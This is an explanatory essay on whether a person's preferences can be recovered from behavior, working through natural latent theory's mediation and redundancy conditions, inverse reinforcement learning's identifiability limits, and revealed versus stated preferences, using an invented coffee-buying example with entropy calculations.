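# Can a person's preferences be recovered from their behavior? Redundancy, natural latents and the limits of inverse reinforcement learning

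## The question and the terms it needs

Preferences are what a person wants or values. Economists rely on them to judge whether a policy leaves people better off, and engineers need them to build software that acts on someone's behalf. Because preferences can't be observed, both groups infer them from behavior, and researchers disagree about how much can be inferred. Two bodies of mathematics bear on this disagreement. Natural latent theory, which concerns hidden variables in general, gives conditions under which different observers of the same data must arrive at the same hidden variable. But a result from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers goals from actions, shows that even a complete account of what someone does is compatible with any account of what she wants.

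Suppose a woman named Ruth buys dark roast coffee most weeks. When a friend asks what she likes, she says strong coffee. She finishes a strong cup when someone hands her one, but leaves half of a weak one. The obvious explanation for why her purchases, statements and reactions agree is that they all result from one fact about her, her preference for strong coffee.

Natural latent theory sets two conditions on that one hidden fact: it must account for the whole connection between the three kinds of behavior (mediation), and any one kind must be enough on its own to reveal it (redundancy). One condition can hold without the other. Redundancy might fail here, because someone who saw only Ruth's receipts could draw the wrong conclusion if she was buying for her husband.

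### Latents, observables and entropy

An observable is any behavior or other data that an observer can record, such as a thermometer reading. A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain the observables, such as the infection behind a fever and a cough. Ruth's receipts and remarks are observables, and her liking for strong coffee is a latent if the model is right.

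Psychologists have used latents since Charles Spearman's studies of intelligence testing in 1904. Extraversion and general intelligence are familiar examples. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) describes the statistical idea that the observed variables become independent of each other once the latent is held fixed.

This is conditional independence, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, illustrate it with a die of unknown bias. To anyone who does not know the die, ten sixes in a row make an eleventh more likely, because they suggest that the die is loaded. To someone who already knows exactly how it is loaded, the ten sixes make no difference. In symbols, two observables X₁ and X₂ are independent given a latent Λ when

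P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Entropy measures the uncertainty about a variable, in bits. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and the toss of a coin with two heads has none. The formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the possible values of X, so the toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, so if it is zero, X determines Y.

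A latent can account for all of the correlation between two observables even when neither observable is enough to identify it, as an example with invented numbers shows. An observer starts out thinking it equally likely that Ruth prefers strong coffee and that she prefers weak, which is one bit of uncertainty. If she prefers strong, she buys dark roast on a given visit with probability 0.8 and praises strong coffee to a friend with probability 0.8. If she prefers weak, both probabilities are 0.2. Given her preference, the purchase and the praise are independent. An observer who does not know her preference will still find them correlated, because they occur together with probability 0.34, where independence would give 0.25. Her preference accounts for all of that correlation. But a single purchase of dark roast only raises the probability that she prefers strong coffee from 0.5 to 0.8, which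 leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Hearing the praise alone would have the same effect.

A latent can also serve its statistical purpose without corresponding to anything in the world. Any set of data fits indefinitely many models, as Borsboom and colleagues stress, so a good fit does not prove that the latent exists. They still think latent variable analysis is hard to justify unless one takes its latents to be real.

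### Stated and revealed preferences

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a subjective comparative evaluation in which a particular person ranks X above Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, with no reference to mental states, but most economists did not go that far. Under his definition, Ruth's preference would simply be the pattern in her choices, and nobody would have to infer it. Whether behavior reveals preferences is therefore a substantive question only if preferences and behavior can differ.

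*Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions of two ways economists learn about preferences. The revealed preference approach uses what people choose, while the stated preference approach uses what they say they would choose in a hypothetical situation. What people say they will do often differs from what they do, and economists call this gap hypothetical bias.

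A statement of what someone wants can leave out something that matters to them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveler who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which she didn't think to rule out. A limited number of choices usually fits more than one preference, and some choices are mistakes. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) accept that a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla reveals a real preference. They are much less willing to say so of a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock, since she may misunderstand the risk. They therefore distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would rationalize a person's actions, from "normative preferences", which represent the person's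 actual interests.

It is unsettled what kind of evidence a statement is. An observer can treat Ruth's remark about strong coffee as more behavior, like a purchase, or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. The remark is observable either way, but the choice affects how much the observer should trust it when it conflicts with her receipts.

Méango and colleagues build a model in which statements and choices depend on the same latent but need not agree. In their retirement example, a worker has an unobserved trait such as risk aversion or health consciousness. Before retirement age, she states how likely she is to retire under various states of health, and later she decides whether to retire. Her forecast and her decision both depend on the trait, but through functions that may differ, because she may misjudge herself or misreport. The model imposes no other link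 between them. A biased statement can therefore still carry information. A job-seeker who reports a 90% chance of accepting each offer differs from one who reports 90% when the wage is high and 10% when it is low, even if both exaggerate.

### Policies, reward functions and planners

A purchase is one choice in one situation. Inverse reinforcement learning deals with a person's policy, which is the rule for what they do in every situation. Ruth's policy covers what she would do if the shop ran out of dark roast, or in cafés she will never enter.

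A reward function represents preferences formally by assigning a number to each action in each situation. It might assign 0.9 to buying dark roast when the shop has it and 0.2 to buying instant. Adding a constant to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the best course of action. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it except for harmless changes like these. The researcher has to state which changes count as harmless.

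Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term "planner" for the procedure that turns a person's reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's rationality and biases. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then p(R) = π, and any pair (p, R) that satisfies this equation is a decomposition of the policy.

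Ruth could have bought dark roast because she likes it and her planner picks what she likes best. She could also be completely indifferent and have a planner that grabs whichever jar is at eye level. Moving the jars would distinguish these explanations, but researchers disagree about whether such experiments can always separate rival decompositions.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy that scores well on it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem for optimal behavior in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts the two uses they had in mind. One was studying human and animal learning. The other was building machines that behave well in some domain,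 since such a machine needs a reward function and an expert's behavior might supply it.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that IRL is closely related to revealed preference. The main difference they see is that current work on eliciting preferences mostly concerns single-step choices, while IRL covers sequences, in which an action may be worth taking only for what it makes possible later. If Ruth walks across town in the rain to a particular coffee shop, for example, it would be a mistake to infer that she likes the rain.

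### What the probabilities range over

A probability of 0.8 that Ruth buys dark roast can mean more than one thing, and the meaning decides what a latent can explain.

Borsboom and colleagues describe a man, John, whose intelligence is two standard deviations below the average and who has a 0.70 probability of answering a simple sum correctly. On one interpretation, John himself has a 70% chance of getting the sum right. On another, the probability describes the population of people at John's level, of whom 70% would certainly answer correctly and 30% would certainly fail, with no randomness in any individual.

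Wentworth and Lorell use probability in yet another sense, as the degree of belief held by a "Bayesian agent", an observer who revises beliefs about an environment as data come in. In this sense, the 0.8 in Ruth's case expresses an observer's uncertainty about what she will do, whether or not her behavior is at all random.

The most important distinction for recovering preferences is between an observer's uncertainty about one person and variation across a population. The two are easy to confuse because an observer who knows only that Ruth is a shopper may well use the population's frequencies as a first guess about her. But her husband of thirty years has little uncertainty left about her, even though shoppers in general still vary widely. A latent that sorts shoppers by whether they like strong or weak coffee may therefore add almost nothing to what he knows about her.

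A model that fits differences between people does not necessarily describe what goes on within each of them. Psychometricians call the assumption that it does "local homogeneity". Testing it would require asking one person the same question repeatedly and wiping their memory each time. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that the standard measurement models support virtually no conclusions about individuals. Weinberger disagreed in 2015, arguing that a latent variable, if it is a cause at all, must be a cause within the individual. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* that Weinberger's argument shows how strong the assumptions behind these models are.

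An observer can also have no uncertainty about a person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows a person's whole policy, and they note that this observer learns nothing more by watching. If an observer knows Ruth's whole policy and the situations she is in, each of her purchases, remarks and reactions has zero entropy for them. Variables with no uncertainty have no correlation, so there is nothing for a latent to explain. There would still be nothing to explain if Ruth were a little random. If she tossed a coin to choose between two roasts, the observer would know the odds in advance, and one toss would carry no information about the next.

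The same observer may still not know what Ruth wants, even with no uncertainty left about her behavior, because she could still be unsure which decomposition is right. A theory that finds latents through correlations in behavior has correlations to use while an observer is still learning how Ruth acts, or when the data come from many people with different policies, but it has none once her policy is known.

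### Four answers

On the most hopeful view, preferences are a latent that observers can recover. If a person's preference meets the conditions that Wentworth and Lorell set out for latents in general, every observer who models her behavior well enough will have a variable that contains it. Armstrong and Mindermann hold that behavior cannot separate preferences from planning, so an observer also needs a normative assumption, which is a judgment about what counts as a reasonable reward or planner that observation cannot supply. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states a more practical position in mathematical form. If one assumes the rule by which a person turns rewards into choices, her behavior identifies the rewards, up to a specified class of changes. The remaining view is that there is no stable preference to recover, because people construct their preferences when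 someone elicits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view to Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993). If it is right, Ruth may have had no settled opinion about coffee until somebody asked.

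## What natural latent theory requires and what it guarantees

The hopeful view rests on a theorem about probabilistic models in general. Wentworth and Lorell begin with a problem made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make the same testable predictions and still have nothing in common internally. In practice, people seem to avoid this problem. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the things a word could refer to before they hear it. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know what would guarantee that two models agree internally.

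The setting has two observers, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same data. Both models give the same probabilities to the observables X₁ and X₂, but they may use different latents. Alice wants to be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers. She wants this to hold whatever latent Bob uses, as long as it accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂. The theorem is that she can be certain of this exactly when her latent is natural.

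### The two conditions, with room for error

Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so each condition has an error attached. For mediation, Wentworth and Lorell use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. Otherwise it is the average number of bits of evidence for P over Q in one observation drawn from P. A latent Λ mediates to within ε_med if

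D( P(Λ, X₁, X₂) ‖ P(Λ) P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ) ) ≤ ε_med.

The second distribution is the one that would hold if Λ accounted for all of the dependence between the observables. With two observables, this divergence equals the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), which is the average amount by which learning X₁ reduces uncertainty about X₂ for someone who already knows Λ.

Redundancy has a simpler error. A latent Λ is redundant to within ε_red if

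H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε_red.

When the error is zero, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Requiring a small entropy is stricter than requiring a small chance of guessing wrong, a distinction that *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* also draws. Suppose X₁ reveals a million-bit latent 99.9% of the time and reveals nothing about it otherwise. A guess based on X₁ would almost always be right, but the redundancy error would be about 1,000 bits.

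Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. The observables are the detailed molecular states of two chunks of gas that are some distance apart and each contain many molecules. Measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. It also approximately mediates between the chunks, because molecular motion is chaotic and, once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk are almost no help in predicting the details of the other. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent.

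The color of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant over small patches of the bicycle's frame, since any patch shows it. It probably doesn't mediate between the patches, because they also share the lighting. By contrast, Ruth's preference in the earlier invented example mediates exactly but has a redundancy error of 0.72 bits.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

Let Λ be any latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂, and let Λ′ be any variable that is redundant over them. Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that Λ determines Λ′, even if Λ and Λ′ come from different people's models.

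In the exact case, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent given any value of Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But redundancy makes f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) the same variable, Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. A variable that is independent of itself can't vary, so Λ determines Λ′, meaning that each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

With errors, the aim is to bound H(Λ′ | Λ), the uncertainty about the redundant variable that remains for someone who knows the mediator. It splits into what X₁ could still reveal about Λ′ and what would remain even after that:

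H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁).

The last term is at most ε_red, because X₁ alone already leaves no more uncertainty than that and knowing Λ as well can't add any. The other term needs one more step:

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂, Λ′; X₁ | Λ) = I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂).

The inequality holds because X₂ and Λ′ together carry at least as much information about X₁ as Λ′ does alone. On the right, the first term is the mediation error, at most ε_med. The second is at most ε_red, since X₁ can't remove more uncertainty about Λ′ than X₂ has left. Adding the pieces gives

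H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell reach the same bound with diagrams. They start from the mediation diagram and attach a copy of Λ′ to each observable in turn. Each copy adds at most one redundancy error.

The bound is useful only when the errors are small compared with the latent's entropy. Another observer's exact mediator would determine Ruth's preference to within 2 × 0.72 = 1.44 bits. Her preference has only one bit of entropy, so the theorem guarantees nothing in her case.

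### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with small errors. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which for a coin is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The two batches are the observables. The bias mediates between them exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because both batches will have the same median unless the coin is close to fair. The first batch determines its own median, and the second leaves an average of about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Wentworth and Lorell compute this figure exactly, then check it with a rough argument. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only when the bias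 is within 0.03 of one half. That interval is about 6% of the range, and one bit of uncertainty there averages to about 0.06 bits over the whole range.

With a mediation error of zero, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave halving this bound as an exercise. The proof uses each observable's redundancy error once, and one of the two is zero here, so the bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, using a normal approximation for the flips.

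The median is not a natural latent, though, because it is a poor mediator. Someone who knows only that the first batch had more heads can still learn a lot about the second batch from the exact count in the first. By the same approximation, the two batches share roughly 3.9 bits of information and the median accounts for about 0.9 of them, so its mediation error is around three bits.

### From the theorem to translation

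Suppose a latent satisfies both conditions. Because it is redundant, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. Because it mediates, it determines every redundant variable, so it is also the largest redundant variable.

If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same observables, each latent determines the other, so the two are isomorphic. If the conditions hold only approximately, each latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the other, where ε_med is the mediation error of one latent and ε_red is the redundancy error of the other. Isomorphism means only that the latents carry the same information. For example, the values "hot" and "cold" of Alice's latent might correspond to the values 1 and 0 of Bob's. The isomorphism doesn't establish whether a latent in a person's behavior represents what that person wants.

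Alice's guarantee only requires Bob's latent to mediate, not to be natural, because every mediator determines a natural latent. But if his latent only mediates, hers isn't guaranteed to determine it. For example, Bob could model the gas with a latent that includes the temperature and the position of every molecule in the first chunk. You could work out Alice's temperature from his latent, but not the molecules' positions from her temperature.

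Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice can't have the guarantee without redundancy. Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ mediates trivially. Someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it has to be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so Alice's latent has to be a function of X₂ as well, and being a function of each is what redundancy means.

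This argument assumes that Alice's own latent mediates. Without that assumption, a latent that always took the same value would pass the test, since every latent determines a constant.

The converse depends on Bob being free to choose any mediator at all, even an absurd one. If there were reasons to think that Bob's models resemble Alice's in some further respect, a latent that fails redundancy might still carry over between them. Wentworth and Lorell therefore claim that their conditions are the most general "absent further constraints".

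### When a natural latent exists

Many pairs of observables have no nontrivial natural latent. In the exact case, redundancy means that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, which Wentworth and Lorell call a deterministic constraint between the observables. Mediation means that the observables are independent given the value of that constraint. An exact natural latent exists if and only if both conditions hold.

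A table can illustrate this, with a row for each value of X₁, a column for each value of X₂, and a mark in every cell whose combination can occur. Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) describes the exact case (∃ means "there exists"), in which the marked cells must form separate blocks that share no row or column, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent within each block. The natural latent is the block's label.

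The blocks in the table depend only on which combinations of values have a probability of exactly zero, so a little noise can merge them. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives an example. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a perfect copy of it. The result of the toss is an exact natural latent of one bit. If a fresh toss replaces the copy 1% of the time, the two variables still share 0.955 bits of information, but all four combinations become possible and the table has a single block. No non-constant function of X₁ is then certain to agree with a function of X₂.

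The same essay connects the two conditions to older work in information theory. In 1973 Gács and Körner measured what two variables have in common by the largest variable that can be computed with certainty from either one alone. In 1975 Wyner measured it by the least information that an exact mediator can carry. The mutual information of the two variables is always at least the first measure and at most the second. If X₂ copies a fair coin toss but flips it 10% of the time, Gács and Körner's measure is zero, the mutual information is 0.531 bits and Wyner's measure is 0.873 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal, which almost any noise prevents. So in practice the theory has to rely on approximate natural latents, and its usefulness depends on how small the errors can be.

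### A looser form of redundancy

One response is to relax redundancy by requiring only that each observable alone be as informative about the latent as both are together, even if neither settles the latent's value. The error for the first observable is then I(Λ; X₂ | X₁), the information about the latent that X₂ adds to X₁. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets this condition and mediation a stochastic natural latent. One that meets the entropy condition and mediation is a deterministic natural latent.

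A commenter on their 2025 post gives the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person gets goose pimples. Suppose both signals change at the same temperature. Someone who has seen the mirror then learns nothing more about the temperature from the skin, and vice versa. But neither signal reveals the exact temperature, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent and not a deterministic one. A closely related variable, whether the temperature is above or below the point at which the mirror fogs, is a deterministic natural latent.

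Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data, because a researcher can search for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. Their guarantee is weaker, however. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* explains that Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's plus some noise independent of everything else. A stochastic natural latent can contain any amount of such noise, since adding an unrelated coin toss to it breaks neither condition.

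Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, as in the bathroom example, with errors not much larger. The exact case is easy to prove because the block label is already deterministic. In August 2025 they announced a proof for the approximate case, with errors about nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found that an intermediate step was invalid, and Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the proof.

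Lorell announced a new proof on August 11, 2026, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic function whose errors add up to at most C times the sum of the errors of any stochastic latent. The constant C is the same for every distribution, and was 1,771 in the first version of the proof. Lorell spent about a month getting language models to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. He didn't publish a prose version because he considered it unreadable. A commenter who had already written his own formal statement of the conjecture confirmed that Lorell's files prove that version too.

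Other commenters have since reported lower constants, first 698 and then 96, and a proof that the constant can't be below 1.948. Another reports a machine-checked proof for any number of observables. The claim therefore looks secure for now, but it is a weak practical guarantee. A constant function is always a candidate, with no redundancy error and a mediation error equal to the mutual information of the observables. At C = 96, the theorem guarantees something better than a constant function only if the stochastic latent's errors total less than about 1% of that mutual information.

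A stronger version of the claim is false. One commenter hoped to keep the mediation error at or below the stochastic latent's level and bound only the redundancy error. Another commenter obtained a counterexample from the language model Claude Opus 5. It uses a coin toss, a noisy copy of that toss, and a latent that reveals X₁ with some small probability and is otherwise blank. This latent slightly reduces the mediation error and has a very small redundancy error. A deterministic function either doesn't reduce the mediation error at all or has a redundancy error at least as large as that of X₁ itself, which can be any number of times larger than the stochastic latent's.

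The theorem about mediators and redundant variables doesn't depend on any of this, because Wentworth and Lorell prove it directly for the deterministic definition. The new result matters because it suggests that a researcher who looks only for deterministic natural latents won't miss cases where a very good stochastic one exists.

### Grouping observables

When there are many data points, someone has to choose how to group them into observables. Take 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. A single roll reveals almost nothing about the bias, so if each roll is a separate observable, redundancy fails badly. A weaker condition holds, since any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000, but the error bound that Wentworth and Lorell can prove from it grows with the number of observables. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other. Each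 half is long enough to give a good estimate by itself, and only two redundancy errors enter the bound.

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* quantifies the difference using the looser form of redundancy. The latent is a normally distributed quantity, and the observables are 24 measurements of it, each with random noise whose spread is half the quantity's own. Someone with a single measurement is missing 2.14 bits of the information that all 24 provide, while someone with all but one is missing only 0.03 bits. If the measurements are split into two groups of twelve, the same formula gives 0.49 missing bits for someone with either group.

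More measurements would not bring the 0.49 bits down to zero. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) explains why, using the die as one of its cases. If Alice and Bob each have a long run of rolls of the same length, adding his run to hers doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate of the die's bias. That adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however much data she started with. The bias accounts for everything the two runs share, but either run alone always gives about half a bit less information about it than both together.

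Behind this is an identity that holds for any latent and any two observables:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = [I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂)] + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

The two redundancy errors are on the left. The bracket is how much more information the latent carries about the observables than they share with each other, and the last term is the mediation error. So an exact mediator has no redundancy error only if it carries exactly as much information as the observables share. For two normally distributed observables with correlation ρ, the best exact mediator has a redundancy error of ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits for each, which rises toward half a bit as the observables become more alike but drops to zero when they are identical. Allowing some mediation error can reduce the redundancy errors, and the best compromise for very similar observables has both kinds of error at about a fifth of a bit. Wentworth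 and Lorell's entropy condition is at least as strict as the looser one, so these lower bounds apply to it too.

An error of a fifth of a bit is small for a latent with many bits of content but serious for a latent with only one. That figure applies to quantities that vary continuously. When a latent has a few well-separated values, grouping observations can make the redundancy error arbitrarily small. For example, ten of Ruth's purchases would leave only about 0.07 bits of uncertainty about her preference, provided that her preference stays the same and the purchases are independent given that preference.

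### What the observers must agree on

Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide some of the data into observables X₁ and X₂, but they needn't agree about everything either of them can observe. The theorem doesn't specify which division to use, though the division affects which latents are natural. For example, temperature mediates between chunks of gas that are some distance apart, but not between chunks so close together that their molecules are still colliding with each other.

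They also have to agree on the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell's bounds allow for errors in mediation and redundancy but not for disagreement about this distribution, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that approximate agreement isn't always enough. In its example, a communication channel takes in a million random bits, X₁, and puts out a million bits, X₂. Alice is almost sure that the channel works and copies its input, while Bob is almost sure that it is broken and puts out unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰.

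For Alice, the million-bit message is an approximate natural latent, with errors of around a billionth of a bit. Bob sees almost no connection to explain, so a latent with no content is natural for him, with equally small errors. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, but their latents differ by a million bits. A longer channel would increase that difference but barely change the KL divergence. So observers whose predictions are close in KL divergence don't necessarily have similar natural latents.

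How much this matters depends on whether 50 bits counts as close. Fifty bits is small next to a million, but it corresponds to odds of about a quadrillion to one, and Alice and Bob expect completely different things from the next message. Several commenters on the post doubt that the result is undesirable. One compares it to a short paper reporting a decisive experiment, which can rightly change how scientists divide up a whole subject. Two people who had watched the same channel for any length of time would not be in Alice and Bob's position, because a single message would settle the question. Still, the example shows that the guarantee can fail when observers have had different evidence about whether two things are connected.

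The post considers several repairs. One is to replace KL divergence with another measure of closeness, which would lose KL divergence's convenient properties. Another is to have both observers look for latents that are natural under a single true distribution, which neither fully knows. The most developed is to require a particular natural latent, built by resampling each observable from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but what a given value of the latent implies about the data differs by only about 100 bits. The post also proves a general bound for this construction, but the bound grows with the number of observables, and the post calls it mediocre.

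## The case that a person's preferences meet the requirements

Ruth likes strong coffee on Monday and still likes it on Friday, whether she is in a shop or at a friend's house. Most of her mistakes each affect only one occasion. One week she misreads a label, and another week she praises a weak cup to be polite. An observer who sees enough occasions can expect the mistakes to cancel out, leaving the preference. If so, a preference can come close to satisfying both of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions even though no single choice reveals it.

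### Errors that average out

This can happen quickly if errors on different occasions are independent. In the earlier example, the observer starts with even odds, and each choice matches Ruth's preference with probability 0.8. Each strong cup she chooses multiplies the odds that she prefers strong coffee by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each weak cup divides them by 4. If four of her five choices are strong, the odds are 4³, or 64 to 1.

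Averaged over the possible counts of strong and weak choices, the observer's remaining uncertainty falls quickly.

| Choices observed | Average uncertainty left (bits) | Chance that most of the choices are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.24 | 5.8% |
| 15 | 0.02 | 0.4% |

With thirty choices, we can treat the first fifteen as one observable and the last fifteen as the other. The two groups are independent given Ruth's preference, so the mediation error is zero. Either group alone leaves about 0.019 bits of uncertainty about her preference, which is the redundancy error. By the theorem about mediators, if another observer's latent mediates exactly between the two groups, it leaves at most 2 × 0.019, or about 0.04, bits of uncertainty about Ruth's preference, compared with 1.44 bits when each observable was a single choice.

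This result depends on Ruth's errors being independent once her preference is fixed. Independence between the groups makes the mediation error zero, and independence within each group makes the redundancy error small. If the shop moved the jars and Ruth therefore picked up the wrong one fifteen times in one group, we would learn no more about her preference from those fifteen purchases than from one, and the uncertainty would go back up to 0.72 bits. If both groups shared an error, mediation would also fail.

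Using different kinds of behavior makes independence between the groups more plausible. Prices and shelf layouts can distort purchases, politeness can distort remarks, and a blocked nose can distort reactions, but few things would distort all three in the same way. Using different kinds of behavior doesn't make independence within a group more plausible, since politeness could distort every remark Ruth makes.

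Her preference must also stay the same while the evidence accumulates, which takes longer the noisier her choices are. If each choice matched her preference with probability 0.6, an observer would need about 165 choices to reach the certainty that fifteen gave before. At one purchase a week, that would take more than three years for a single group. The observer also has to know that her choices match her preference more often than not. Someone who believed the opposite would draw the wrong conclusion from the same purchases with equal confidence.

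Noisy behavior can reveal a stable aim even in organisms much simpler than people. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth describes how the bacterium E. coli finds sugar. Its readings of the sugar concentration are extremely noisy, so it follows the trend, swimming on while the concentration rises and tumbling into a random new direction when it falls. An observer would learn almost nothing from one tumble, but if someone drops a sugar cube into a tray of the bacteria, they all converge on it. Biologists describe the bacterium as having goals, but Wentworth complains that they have no way to get from a model of its chemistry to those goals. Averaging over its movements can show where the bacterium tends to end up, but calling that a preference is a further step.

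Wentworth's other example in the interview shows that persistence can fail even without errors. Well-known theorems seem to imply that a system nobody can exploit for free money behaves as if it had one fixed set of preferences. Wentworth expected this to hold for an ideal financial market but found that it doesn't, because the theorems assume that history makes no difference. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later hold 150 of each. They might then trade the shares one for one or two for one, depending on whether the trades in between enriched those who like Apple or those who like Google. An observer who averaged over the market's trades would be averaging over different preferences. Whether people resemble markets in this way is an empirical question, and the coffee example assumes that Ruth does not.

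### Wentworth's claims about values

Wentworth's published claims are more cautious than the claim that each person's preferences are a natural latent in her behavior. Most of them use the older, informal term "natural abstraction", which means a summary of some part of the world that keeps whatever is relevant to distant parts. He expects many different kinds of mind to arrive at such summaries. His example is the concept of a tree. A tree is a very complicated object with an accidental evolutionary history, but the concept captures what you can learn from one tree about trees elsewhere.

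Wentworth is most confident in the claim that the things people value are natural abstractions. People care about things in the world, not just their impressions of them, although the concepts they use to pick those things out are in their heads. If those concepts are natural abstractions, other observers will have them too. Wentworth once put the probability of this, together with the wider hypothesis that different minds converge on the same abstractions, at about 70%, and later raised it to at least 85%. In Ruth's case, the claim would mean that any good observer has the concept of strong coffee, but the observer would still need to find out whether she likes it.

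He has also claimed that people's notion of their values is a natural abstraction of their actual values, by which he meant, in that discussion, a pile of heuristics inherited from evolution. On this view, the notion is a simpler model of that pile, and it summarizes whatever can be learned from one person's values about the values of people far away. The claim is about what people have in common, so a taste that varies from shopper to shopper, like Ruth's for strong coffee, would mostly be left out of the summary.

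Wentworth has said that he is agnostic about whether the values themselves are a natural abstraction, and that one of his early essays failed to distinguish this from the claim about the things people value. The main kind of argument that inclines him against the idea is that values seem to differ widely between cultures.

The averaging argument depends on a claim different from these, about a single person and her behavior. Her preference could be a natural latent in her choices even if human values in general are not a natural abstraction. Observers could also all share her concepts and still be unable to tell what she wants, because her choices are too erratic or her errors too similar to one another.

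### Values as what best compresses reward signals

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell have since proposed an account of what a person's values are. They start from the observation that people talk about their own values as things they can be wrong about. Someone might say that she thought she wanted something, but tried it and was disappointed. If people learn about their values, they must have evidence about them, and Wentworth and Lorell propose that this evidence is the brain's reward signals, such as enjoyment and disgust.

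On this account, the brain looks for a compact explanation of its rewards. A model compresses data if stating the model and describing the data with it takes fewer bits than describing the data directly. Suppose Ruth drinks 365 cups of coffee, half of them strong, and finds each one either pleasant or unpleasant. Listing her reactions directly takes about 365 bits. Someone who knows which cups were strong and assumes that she enjoys 80% of strong cups and dislikes 80% of weak ones can describe the same reactions in about 264 bits, plus a few to state the assumption.

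Wentworth and Lorell define a person's values as whatever consistent valuation best compresses her reward signals. They compare values to an object in a computer-generated video. The object exists only in the video, but a viewer can discover a scratch on it and correctly predict that the scratch will be there when the object turns around again. Without assuming there is an object, the viewer would find the images much harder to predict. They argue that values can be real in the same sense, without being a physical thing in the world or in the brain.

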